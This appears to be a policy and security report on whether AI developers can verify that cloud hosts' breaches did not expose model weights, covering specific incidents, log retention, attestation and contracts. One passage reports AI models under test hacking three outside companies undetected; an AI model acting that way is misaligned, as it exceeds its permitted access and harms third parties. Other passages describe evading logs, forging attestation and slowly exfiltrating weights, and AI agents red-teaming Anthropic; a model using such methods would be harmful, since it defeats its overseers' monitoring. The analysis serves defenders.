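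Nine days passed between the second intrusion and Fireworks' first message to Notion, and another week passed before Notion's customers heard anything. Notion caused little of that delay, since it wrote to customers the day after it received the final data. Fireworks' first message was misleading, though probably not on purpose. It described a small amount of data in which Notion found only test material, so for four days Notion had reason to think its users were safe.

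Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning of November 3 and, on November 4, deleted everything it had stored there. This kept the intruder from getting any more of the data, but it could also have destroyed the best record of what the intruder had already seen. The deletion seems to have done no harm, because Fireworks could still supply a copy of the affected data four days later. A developer in the same position should ask its host to preserve a copy of the data and the access logs before deleting anything.

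Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces (areas where teams or individuals work) were affected. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, so a thief would have to guess the author from the text. Affected customers could retrieve and read their own transcripts. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), Notion was also reporting by November 17 that keys for other companies' services had been exposed.

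Fireworks should not have had the chats, because it had promised in its contract with Notion not to keep any data. But Notion wrote on its help page that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used," as Cornelißen quotes it. Fireworks said that its inference service kept no data by default and that it had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from it. Notion's and Fireworks' statements could both be true if Notion's sorting jobs ran through some other part of the system.

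Notion had no easy way to check the promise before the breach. A SOC 2 report might have described a policy of deleting data without showing that Fireworks followed it for Notion's jobs. Nanos and colleagues report that an outside investigation found some AI hosts were not keeping similar promises, and that OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts, then dropped 125 offerings that advertised zero retention.

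Notion's notice does not mention model weights. Notion had been running open models at Fireworks, so it may have had no secret weights there.

### Keys to Cursor's and Uber's storage

Two other customers lost data from their own cloud storage because Fireworks held keys to it. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding sessions. An attacker used the key to copy the records and found some customers' passwords and keys in them. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's business tools and, on October 29, planted a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's online marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

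Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, credits the company's own monitoring with spotting the intruder. It gives no date for the theft of the key or for any warning from Fireworks. Cursor was otherwise fairly open. It began notifying users on October 30, sent administrators lists of the keys to replace, and accepted some of the blame because it had stored the data and issued the credentials. It also listed nine things the attack had not affected, including customers' code repositories and the Cursor app. Model weights are not on the list, even though Cursor calls Fireworks its "training and inference vendor." Cursor may have had no private weights at Fireworks, or it may have privately told the people concerned.

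Uber had created a storage area for a service provider, which David identifies as Fireworks, and kept images of driver's licenses there. On October 7, an intruder used the provider's credentials to get in. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's alarms did not go off because the login was valid. The provider told Uber two days later, on October 9, and Uber cut the connection.

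Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on October 6, the day before the intruder opened Uber's storage. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. But if the credentials were part of the same theft, an immediate warning to every customer whose systems Fireworks could log in to might have protected Uber's data. Fireworks would have had to send it before knowing which keys the intruder had, as a notice duty triggered by suspicion would require.

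Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on November 10 disclosing that the breach affected 149,346 people in the United States. State law required that disclosure but none about model weights, and the customers whose weights the intruder reached remain unnamed.

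## Proving that weights were not copied: logs, retention and burden of proof

Fireworks AI reported no evidence of access to customers' models a month before it disclosed that an intruder had reached some of their weights. The first statement may still have been accurate when Fireworks made it, because "no evidence of access" means only that the company had found none. The customer usually can't tell whether investigators checked a complete record of file reads and matched each one to the customer's own work, the records had expired, or nobody had looked yet.

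A company can also have no evidence because it never noticed the intruder. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI models it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier that year without being detected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic found out by reviewing its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If the three companies had noticed nothing, each could until then have honestly told its customers that it had no evidence of an intrusion.

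### What a clean search is worth

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found something. Let p be the chance, before anyone searches, that the intruder copied the weights, and let d be the chance that the surviving logs would show a copy if there was one. Assuming no false alarms, the chance of a copy after a clean search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If intruders copy the weights in 20% of intrusions (p = 0.2) and log searches detect 95% of copies (d = 0.95), then 1,000 intrusions would include 200 copies, of which the searches would find 190 and miss 10. The searches would also find nothing in the 800 intrusions without copying. Intruders would therefore have copied the weights in 10 of the 810 cases where a search found nothing, or about 1.2%.

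Now suppose the intruder had access for 90 days and was equally likely to have made the copy on any of them, but the logs cover only the last 30. The chance of detecting a copy, d, falls to a third of 0.95, or about 0.32. The search now misses about 137 of the 200 copies, and the chance that a copy was made despite a clean search is 14.6%. That chance is higher than before because the logs cover only part of the intrusion, even if the investigators were equally careful in both cases.

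| Days of logs, out of 90 | If p was 5% | If p was 20% | If p was 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 60 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 27% |
| 30 | 3.5% | 14.6% | 41% |
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The value of p is a judgment about the intruder. A criminal group that resells stolen logins probably has less interest in weights than a foreign intelligence service does. People can reasonably disagree about p, but they should be able to agree on most of d, because someone at the provider knows which logs exist and how far back they go.

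It is easy to overestimate d, the probability that the logs would catch a copy. Three logs that each catch 80% of copies would together catch 99.2% if they failed independently. But if all three pass through the same collection software, one fault can disable them all. A skilled intruder will also look for a copying method that the logs miss, or delete the entries.

Short log retention is weakest against a theft that takes only minutes. A terabyte sent out evenly over 90 days is about 11 gigabytes a day, which might not set off a traffic volume alarm, but because the copying would happen every day, even 30 days of logs would record some of it.

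### The traces a copy could leave

| Trace | What investigators would look for | Who has the record | How a copy might avoid leaving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage reads | A request for the weights file from an unfamiliar login or address | The provider, and the customer if it turned the log on | The intruder reads the disk underneath the storage service, so there is no request |
| Snapshots (copies of a whole disk at one moment) | A snapshot nobody ordered, or one shared with a strange account | The customer, if someone made it through the customer's account; otherwise only the provider | The provider's own backup and repair tools copy disks without the customer seeing it |
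| Key use | A request to the provider's key service to decrypt the weights | Usually both | A machine that is running the model has already decrypted them |
| Network volume | A terabyte going somewhere new | The customer for its own virtual network, the provider for everything else | The intruder sends it slowly, or to another account at the same provider |

Reads are also hard to interpret. Every server that starts up to answer users' questions loads the weights, so a busy model's file may have thousands of legitimate reads a day. A read by an intruder using one of those servers' logins would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

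A copy made inside the provider may never touch the customer's network. Suppose Linden rents machines from Harrow, joined in a private virtual network, and logs all traffic in and out of it. The disk with the weights is on a separate storage server. An intruder using a Harrow technician's login orders the storage system to copy that disk to a volume in an account he has rented under a false name. The data moves between storage servers over Harrow's internal network. A week later he downloads it from his own account as an ordinary customer would.

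Linden's traffic log would be complete and accurate but contain no record of the theft, so its d for this kind of copy is close to zero. Harrow has records of the order, the internal transfer and the download, probably in three separate systems. If it has deleted the records of the order and the transfer, the download looks like ordinary business.

### Logs that expired and logs that never arrived

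The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft lacked the logs to establish how Storm-0558 got a Microsoft signing key. Microsoft suspects the key was taken in the group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group. That inference is only as reliable as Microsoft's ability to detect other intrusions, and Microsoft had missed the compromised laptop that gave the group access in 2021.

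The start date of the email thefts is uncertain for a similar reason. Microsoft gave it as May 15, 2023, but the board heard that the thefts might have begun earlier, because the date depended on logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days. The State Department reported the intrusion on June 16, and 30 days before that is May 17. When the first known sign of an intruder falls close to the start of the logs, the intrusion may have started earlier. Microsoft had some evidence for its date, since the first malicious activity it found came days after the group set up its servers. However, the board describes those servers only as the first ones identified, and there might have been others.

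From September 2 to 19, 2024, Microsoft lost logs it had meant to keep because a bug stopped some of its monitoring agents, the programs that collect log entries, from uploading them properly. Microsoft noticed on September 5 and began restarting the agents periodically, which recovered some of the data, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* extends the period to early October and attributes the fault to a botched repair of the logging service.

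The gaps affected some of the records an investigator would want first. Heimdal Security lists sign-in and activity logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity system for businesses, and alerts from Sentinel, its security-monitoring service. Microsoft told customers that the fault was unrelated to any security compromise and had not interrupted any service, so customers had no outage to alert them. Business Insider first reported the problem in October. Microsoft said it had contacted all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

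A customer who didn't know that logs were missing would assume nothing had happened during those two weeks. If someone had signed in with a stolen password on September 10, a later search might have found no trace of it, and the customer would have given that result far too much weight. Standard cloud contracts promise notice of security breaches, but a failed log collector probably doesn't count as one, so a developer should also ask its host for notice of lost logs.

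### How long the review board wanted providers to keep logs

Two of the board's 2024 recommendations deal with this. Recommendation 5 covers identity systems and anything else that could give access to a provider's whole environment, such as its root keys. The board wanted providers to log all access to those systems and the private keys in them, analyze the logs continuously, and keep them for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It thought ten years or more might be appropriate for some valuable logs. Storm-0558's key dated from 2016 and still worked in June 2023, so a provider following this rule would have had seven years of records to search, including those from 2021.

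In Recommendation 10, the board called for a minimum standard for free logs of access to customers' data. It wanted a task force led by CISA to set the standard, and providers to keep the logs for at least six months by default.

Six months would be long enough for a theft that somebody soon suspects. The board wanted longer for signing keys, presumably because a thief can hold one for years before using it. The same is true of model weights, at least while the model is worth running, so developers would do better to ask for the period in recommendation 5. The cost is small. If a developer's storage log grows by ten million one-kilobyte entries a day, two years of logs take up about 7.3 terabytes, which costs about $170 a month at the standard price for Amazon's S3 storage.

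Microsoft has nearly adopted recommendation 5 for its own identity system. It now keeps that system's security logs for two years, which covers the whole life of its current signing keys, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). This nearly meets the board's test when keys are replaced often. If a key is in use for a month, the log from its first day is kept for 23 months after the key expires. Microsoft also reported collecting security logs centrally from more than 99% of its network devices, where signs of a large transfer might appear.

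Recommendation 10 has had less effect. Microsoft's 180-day default for standard audit logs matches the recommended six months, but Microsoft chose it before the board reported. AWS's free event history has long covered 90 days and excluded reads of individual files. Providers do not appear to have a common standard yet.

### Anthropic's statements about Cathedral

In October 2026 Anthropic said that Cathedral, a security startup that had broken into its systems, had not reached its model weights. Cathedral was testing Anthropic's defenses under the company's program for outside researchers. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software, the Washington Post reported on October 26. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models.

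凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), in Chinese, is the fullest summary of the newspaper's account. Anthropic confirmed access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not accessed customers' messages, the models' answers, the code of its AI systems or its model weights. It added that Cathedral had first tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic closed the access routes, informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it.

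The statement about weights is very probably true. Developers don't normally store weights in personnel software, and a firm hoping to sell security services had little reason to steal them. But Anthropic published hardly any evidence for it. The press reports include no dates for the search, no list of the logs Anthropic checked and no findings by an outside firm. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done. If that is right, Anthropic could not rely on Cathedral's account and had to determine how far the intrusion went from its own records. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that Cathedral's report is still a draft and that nobody has independently settled the dispute.

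Anthropic also made a broader claim, that it had "no evidence that anyone exploited these vulnerabilities outside of Cathedral" (quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). This is much harder to support, because it covers unknown people over however long the flaws existed, and some of the relevant logs may belong to the software suppliers, which neither side has named. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some" of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. Logs can record far more than monitoring flags, so this doesn't mean Anthropic has no record of the rest. But a reader who wants to estimate d for an earlier, stealthier visitor has no evidence beyond the word "some."

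Each side had a commercial interest in its version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the newspaper's invitation and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem in how Anthropic managed outside software.

Anthropic had used similar wording in April, when members of a private online forum got access to its unreleased Mythos model, reportedly through the login of someone who worked for a contractor. While still investigating, Anthropic said there was no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The users could run the model, which is different from having its weights.

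A developer or host could publish a more detailed statement without helping attackers much. It could say that the weights are in a storage system that logs every read, that the logs are complete between two given dates, and that investigators matched every read to a known job. It could also name an outside firm that repeated the log search. Such a statement would be more useful because a customer could dispute it.

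### The presumption in American health-privacy law

In a contract like Harrow's, missing logs help the provider, since it owes notice only once it confirms access. The breach rule of HIPAA, the US federal law on medical records, instead puts the burden of proof on the organization holding the data. A hospital or insurer must presume a breach after any unpermitted access to unencrypted patient data, unless it demonstrates "a low probability" that someone has compromised the data.

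The company must weigh at least how sensitive and identifiable the data is, who received it, whether that person acquired or viewed it, and how far the company has reduced the risk. It must keep a record of its reasoning. The rule also binds cloud providers that hold patient records, which must notify their customer within 60 days of discovering a breach. Until 2013, companies instead asked whether an incident posed a significant risk of harm to the patient, but the health department came to think that test was too subjective.

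Under such a rule, Harrow could no longer benefit from deleting its logs after ten days, because without them it could not show that the weights had not been copied and would have to tell Linden.

The HIPAA wording would need two changes to work for weights. First, its presumption applies only when someone has accessed the data, so Harrow could argue that the intruder in its technician's account never opened Linden's disk. A rule for weights should apply as soon as an intruder controls an account or machine that could read them.

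Second, a provider could meet the "low probability" standard just by assuming that theft is rare. If Harrow has no logs but claims that p was only 1%, the formula gives a 1% chance that the weights were copied. That is lower than the 1.2% from the thorough search above, which started from a p of 20%. The rule should therefore require Harrow to show that its logs cover the whole time the intruder could have read the disk, and that a copy would have appeared in them.

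### Should providers have to presume that weights are gone?

The best argument for a presumption is that the provider alone decides how long to keep its logs, so missing logs should count against it. A presumption also leads to earlier notice, which gives the developer a chance to save evidence. Harrow found the intruder on March 5. If it had told Linden that day, Linden could have asked it to preserve the logs from March 1, which were due for deletion on March 11. By March 19, when Harrow confirmed the theft, those logs would have been gone.

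Notice would also be easy to give. Harrow would send one confidential message to a security team that can replace its keys, move its other copies and start watching for its model on third-party websites. A hospital, by comparison, may have to write to half a million patients, many of whom can do little with the letter.

Providers would object that a single technician's account may be able to open thousands of customers' disks. A presumption that all of them had been copied would produce thousands of warnings for one stolen password, nearly all false, and customers would learn to ignore them. FedRAMP's old one-hour rule was similarly broad, and few providers seem to have followed it. Customers could limit the problem by registering the few volumes that hold weights, but the provider would have to guard the register closely because it would show attackers which volumes are most worth stealing.

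A false alarm could also harm the developer. If a theft is presumed, the developer might have to send a report to the EU's AI Office, or decide whether to tell investors about something that probably never happened. Extortionists might also claim to have copied weights, knowing that the provider could not prove otherwise. For these reasons, the presumption should apply only between the provider and the customer. Harrow would have to warn Linden and hand over its logs, and Linden would then make its own estimate of whether its weights had been copied before telling anyone else.

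With those limits, the case for a presumption is stronger than the case against it. Developers need not wait for legislation. Linden could ask Harrow for a clause like this: "If an unauthorised person gains control of any account or system able to read a registered volume, Harrow will notify Linden within 24 hours and treat the volume as copied, unless complete logs for the whole period show that it was not." Harrow might refuse the last part or charge for it, but Linden would at least learn how much confidence Harrow has in its logs.

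## What a frontier developer can check for itself

The clause Linden could ask Harrow for would shift the burden of proof, but Harrow would still hold nearly all the evidence. Linden can gather some evidence itself. Cloud providers and chip makers sell several safeguards that show a customer what happens in the infrastructure beneath its account, or that make a stolen file useless. Each helps with only some kinds of provider-side compromise.

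### Logs of the provider's own staff

Google offers some customers Access Transparency, which adds an entry to the customer's log when Google staff access the customer's content. The entry lists the file or system, the time, the stated reason (such as a support case) and roughly where the employee was. A companion feature requires staff to wait for the customer's approval. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs a customer's data to solve a support problem must ask the customer, who can refuse.

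If Harrow had offered such a log, it might have exposed the theft of Linden's weights. Suppose the intruder copied the disk on March 3 with the ordinary repair tool, and the log recorded a disk copy for "hardware repair." Linden's staff could have asked Harrow for the repair ticket. If no disk had failed, they would have discovered the theft 16 days before Harrow confirmed it.

An empty log is much weaker evidence. These features record staff access through the provider's approved tools on covered services. Microsoft doesn't ask for approval in emergencies outside its normal procedures, or when an engineer comes across customer data while repairing the platform. An intruder who gets into the storage system by another route may leave no entry. Storm-0558's forged tokens made the group look like the victims' own employees, so neither feature would have caught it.

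Amazon instead says that its current servers, built on a design called Nitro, give its staff no way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory, and its service terms include this promise. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. It worked from design documents and interviews with engineers, so its review is good evidence about the design but can't show what happened on a particular server at a particular time. If Amazon is right, there is no staff access to log, so customers have no access records to check.

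### Encryption keys the provider does not hold

Cloud storage systems normally encrypt files, but the provider usually holds the keys. The encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against an intruder who can order the storage system to decrypt the file.

AWS and Google let customers keep the master key in equipment of their own, outside the provider's buildings. The weights are locked with a data key, and the data key is locked with the master key. To open the file, the provider's system has to send the locked data key to the developer's key service, which unlocks it, returns it and logs the request. (Keys that a customer "manages" inside the provider's own key service are a weaker arrangement, because the provider still runs the hardware.)

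A thief who copies only the stored volume gets a terabyte of encrypted data he can't read. There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit keys, so he can't guess the right one. Even if Harrow had deleted its records, Linden could check its own key log for March 1 to 5, match every request to a server it had started, and conclude that the copied volume was worthless.

That conclusion depends on what happened to the data key earlier. If a server fetched the key in February and the intruder copied it from that server's memory on March 2, Linden's March log would show nothing wrong. Linden therefore needs records going back to when it last changed the data key, and it should re-encrypt the weights with a new key fairly often. Key requests also pass through Harrow's systems, so an intruder who controls those systems could make his own request look like one from a Linden server. Google attaches a reason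 to each request, but the customer has to trust Google that the reason is accurate.

Holding the key outside the provider's systems also creates a risk of outages. If Linden's key service fails, no new server can load the model. Some developers will leave their keys with the provider for that reason.

### One key release, step by step

Linden can make its key service demand better proof of who is asking. Newer server processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The provider's software, which could normally read that memory, then sees only encrypted data. Nvidia's recent AI chips can join such a machine over an encrypted link. The industry calls this confidential computing, and it comes with remote attestation, in which a chip sends cryptographic proof of the software it is running. A key release would go like this:

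1. Linden builds the software image that will run its model and computes the image's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single byte. It adds the hash to a list of approved images.
2. Harrow starts a machine from that image. Before the software runs, the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded, called the measurement.
3. The new machine creates a private key and a matching public key inside its encrypted memory. It contacts Linden's key service, which replies with a random number it has never used before.
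4. The processor writes a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, its security settings, the random number and a hash of the public key. It signs the report with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The AI chips sign reports on their own firmware and settings.
5. Linden's key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, the measurement against its list, and the firmware against known flaws. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can replay an old report.
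6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the machine's public key and sends it. Only that machine can open the message. It decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.

Linden should run these checks itself. Some providers offer to check the reports for their customers, but Linden would then be relying on the provider again.

For each request, Linden records the time, the signed reports, the chips' identifiers, the version of the data key and the decision, including refusals. Suppose the log shows 412 releases between March 1 and 5, and Linden's records show that it started 412 servers. If Harrow's intruder captured those servers' disks and memory through Harrow's management software, he got only encrypted data. If the log showed a 413th release, or a refused request from a machine that nobody at Linden had started, Linden would have a warning before Harrow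 gave one. An outside expert could repeat the checks months later, because verifying the signatures requires only the manufacturers' public certificates.

The measurement covers the software as it was when the machine started. It doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a bug in Linden's own program, so Linden still has to check the machine's logs for signs of an intrusion.

### What attestation cannot establish

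A chip can't run a model on encrypted data at a useful speed, so it has to decrypt the weights, and it does so in a building the provider controls. The makers of these chips designed the protection mainly against hostile software and generally treat an attacker who can open the server as outside its scope.

This exclusion matters because, in work published since 2025, academic groups with physical access to servers have used inexpensive equipment to defeat the memory protection of both Intel and AMD processors. In some cases they recovered the secret key that a processor uses to sign its reports. Anyone with that key can forge a report that passes every check in step 5, even if the machine has no protection. The same weakness undermines the attestation of AI chips attached to such a processor, since the developer relies on both the processor's report and the chip's.

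A stolen signing key could also come from a chip that Linden never rented. Linden can reduce this risk by agreeing with Harrow on a list of chip identifiers when Harrow installs the machines, and refusing any chip not on the list. A forger would then have to open a server that contains a listed chip.

These results weaken Linden's conclusion about the March intrusion less than they might seem to. Harrow's intruder worked remotely through a stolen login and would have needed an accomplice in the building. Attestation is good evidence against a remote intruder but poor evidence against a bribed technician. To rule out a technician, Linden needs door records, camera footage and proof that nobody opened the servers, all of which Harrow holds.

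Google has shown some confidence in the technology by relying on confidential computing when it lets large customers run its Gemini models in their own data centers. But availability varies by chip, and a developer that uses several makes of chip, as Anthropic does, may not have the same protection everywhere.

### Metering what leaves the building

Model weights are much larger than a model's answers, so limiting outgoing traffic can slow a thief without disrupting users. When it strengthened its security in May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which restrict data leaving the places where it keeps weights.

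If a group of Linden's servers sends out answers at 2 megabytes a second, with a cap of 4, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need almost six days to send a terabyte, and outgoing traffic would be double its usual rate the whole time. If he added only 5% to the usual traffic, to pass for ordinary variation, he would need about 116 days. He could shorten this by storing each weight less precisely. Halving the file this way would halve the time and might only slightly reduce the model's ability.

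A developer can also use a meter to come close to proving that no copy left. If the outgoing data totals less than the smallest useful copy of the weights, nobody sent a whole copy by that route. For a half-terabyte copy, Linden's ordinary answers would exceed that total in just under three days, so the raw total couldn't rule out a copy leaving during a four-day intrusion. But Linden knows which answers it sent, so it can subtract them and check whether the remainder is large enough to include a copy.

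A counter in Linden's own software would miss a copy sent between Harrow's storage servers, as in the case where the intruder rented an account under a false name. An independent meter would have to be on the cables that leave Linden's part of the building, and belong to Linden or an outside firm. That is practical if Linden rents a whole hall with a few known connections. On shared machines, Linden's traffic mixes with that of thousands of other customers, and Harrow could hardly let Linden count all of it. A network meter would also miss a copy that a technician carried out on a drive.

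### What developers say about attackers inside their hosts

Anthropic has published the most about these checks and has also had the most pointed argument over them. Its updated policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists non-binding security plans from October 2024, including requiring more than one person to approve access to weights, keeping security logs in one place, and planting fake weights as a trap. Fake weights suit this problem well because nobody has an honest reason to open them, so any access is strong evidence of an intruder. If nobody opens them, that is only weak evidence that the real weights are safe, because an intruder may have gone straight to those.

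In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, called the ASL-3 standard, to its most capable model. Anthropic reported that the security measures were meant to protect weights against "non-state threat actors." The measures included more than 100 controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights. Days earlier, on May 14, the company had amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. The policy defined these as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process model weights.

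That November, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its hosts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains these standards, promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run machines that hold Anthropic's weights, the promise had to cover espionage by those companies, and that Anthropic probably could not keep it.

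Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company made no exceptions for cloud environments, then pointed to the May 14 change. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the threat was "out of scope," and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka said the disagreement was over whether "insiders" means only Anthropic's own staff or also its hosts' staff. He thought the wider reading would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, though readers had expected it to exclude only 50 to 100. The employee answered that far fewer people at the partners had authorized access to weights, and offered to press for clearer wording.

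Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. Critics thought that was too high, since executives would risk prison and the company its reputation. They are probably right about executives, but the intrusions at Microsoft and Fireworks required only an outsider who had obtained the host's keys or logins, not a dishonest host. The policy promised to resist criminals but excluded technicians, and it did not plainly say how it would treat a criminal who steals a technician's login.

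Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions tied required protections to a model's capabilities and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and reports on risk instead. It has argued that some of the old commitments made sense only if the rest of the industry adopted them.

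OpenAI has been less specific in public about attackers inside its cloud providers. But in 2024 it called for AI chips that could attest to their own state, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip. It has since described controls on access and outgoing traffic, and monitoring for theft. Google DeepMind sets its security goals using levels from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The third level is meant to withstand insiders. Google mostly runs its models in its own data centers, so any rogue technician there would be its own employee, and it would already have the logs.

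Outsiders have verified very little of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that will elect most of the company's directors. Since April 2026, it has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. This power is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to test a cloud host. No developer appears to have published an outside expert's finding on whether a host's staff, or someone using their logins, could reach the developer's weights.

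### The contracts that CoreWeave filed

A few of the AI developers' private cloud contracts have become public because one host, CoreWeave, listed its shares. CoreWeave, which depends heavily on a few customers, has filed its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023. Both filed versions omit terms that CoreWeave considered confidential.

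| | OpenAI | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An unauthorized person gets at OpenAI's confidential information, or into a subcontractor's facilities associated with it | Unauthorized or accidental access to, or loss or use of, Meta's confidential information, including any files it stores |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; CoreWeave removed the words that follow | "Immediately"; CoreWeave removed the outer limit |
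| Content of the notice | The nature of the incident, CoreWeave's response and its advice | The same, plus the Meta resources affected and a contact |
| Evidence | CoreWeave must preserve all related records and cooperate fully | All information about the incident, though perhaps only what Meta needs to comply with privacy law |
| Inspection by the customer | OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses | No such right in the published text |

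These terms are much better for a developer than the big clouds' standard terms. Both contracts cover trade secrets as well as personal data. The Meta contract includes files "created" on the service, so CoreWeave could not argue that a model trained there was never provided to it. The OpenAI contract defines an incident "irrespective of cause," which largely avoids the question of whose breach it was.

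The duty to preserve records is the most valuable term for OpenAI, but it applies only to a security incident, and there may not be one until somebody has reached confidential information. If Linden had this contract with Harrow, Harrow could still say on March 5 that it had found an intruder but that no security incident had occurred yet, and its logs from March 1 would expire on March 11. The clause about subcontractors' facilities is stricter because it doesn't require any sign that the intruder read anything, so a break-in at a subcontractor's building would trigger notice sooner than one at CoreWeave's own.

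OpenAI's right to test covers probing and attempted break-ins, which is more than most cloud customers get. OpenAI must give the results to CoreWeave, which may treat most of them as its own confidential information. Tests, like audits, are better at finding weaknesses than at finding past intrusions. Neither contract's published text contains an ordinary audit clause, but one could be in the attached security standards, which CoreWeave did not file.

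The OpenAI contract also restricts what CoreWeave may record. CoreWeave may collect data about the running of the service only for purposes such as measuring performance and monitoring security events, and the data must not reveal OpenAI's information. This protects OpenAI, because detailed logs would show its host how it trains models. But a host that records less has less evidence after an intrusion, so a developer negotiating such a clause should list the logs it wants kept.

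The two contracts also limit liability differently. Both lift the liability cap for a breach of confidentiality. Under the Meta contract, however, a security failure is not a breach of confidentiality, so a cap of undisclosed size would apply to most thefts. The published OpenAI contract has no such sentence, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the cap does not apply to stolen weights.

Anthropic's registration for its stock listing reveals less. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits filed in October, which include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease and two office leases. Large parts are blacked out, and none of the exhibits Rijo lists is a contract for cloud services. Anthropic also signed a hosting deal with CoreWeave in April 2026, but nobody outside the two companies seems to know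 whether Anthropic got the same terms as OpenAI.

American securities rules let companies keep contracts made in the ordinary course of business out of their filings, unless the business substantially depends on them. According to the newsletter article *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the price and states that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. It also mentions that SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic. These disclosures do not show what SpaceX must tell Anthropic after a break-in.

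### Could Linden rule out a theft?

Linden's chances depend mostly on where its weights were, and in what form, when the intruder got in.

| Where the weights were | What Linden has in its own records | Could it rule out a remote intruder? | Could it rule out someone inside the building? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In storage only, under a key Linden holds | Every request for the key | Yes, if the records go back to the last key change | Yes, on the same condition |
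| Decrypted on ordinary shared machines | Activity in its own account | No | No |
| On dedicated machines that passed attestation | Key releases, chip identifiers and a traffic meter | Very nearly | No, without Harrow's physical records |

With encrypted storage, Linden only needs to show that anyone who copied the file couldn't open it. This makes old models and backups the easiest weights to protect. Linden would still have to trust its own key service and the staff who run it.

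On shared machines, the provider's software can read the decrypted weights in memory, and Linden gets no record when it does. Perhaps one such theft in ten would show up in Linden's own logs. If the chance that the weights had been copied was 20% before Linden searched its logs, finding nothing would lower it only to about 18% by Bayes' rule, so Linden would have to depend on Harrow's logs.

Dedicated machines with attestation give the strongest assurance for a model in use. If every key release went to a machine on the agreed list and the meter shows no unexplained traffic, a remote intruder could have taken the weights only by exploiting an unknown flaw in the chips or Linden's software and also getting past the meter. Linden could reasonably tell its board that no remote intruder had taken the weights. It could not rule out theft by a technician who had time alone with the servers.

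Linden can vouch only for the copies it has protected in this way. If the same model also runs on shared machines at another host, the thief may have stolen it there. To help trace a leak, Linden could change the last digits of a few thousand weights differently for each host, which would have no noticeable effect on the model's answers. If the file later appeared on a stranger's server and Linden could get a copy, those digits would show which host had lost it, unless the thief had trained the model further or rounded the weights.
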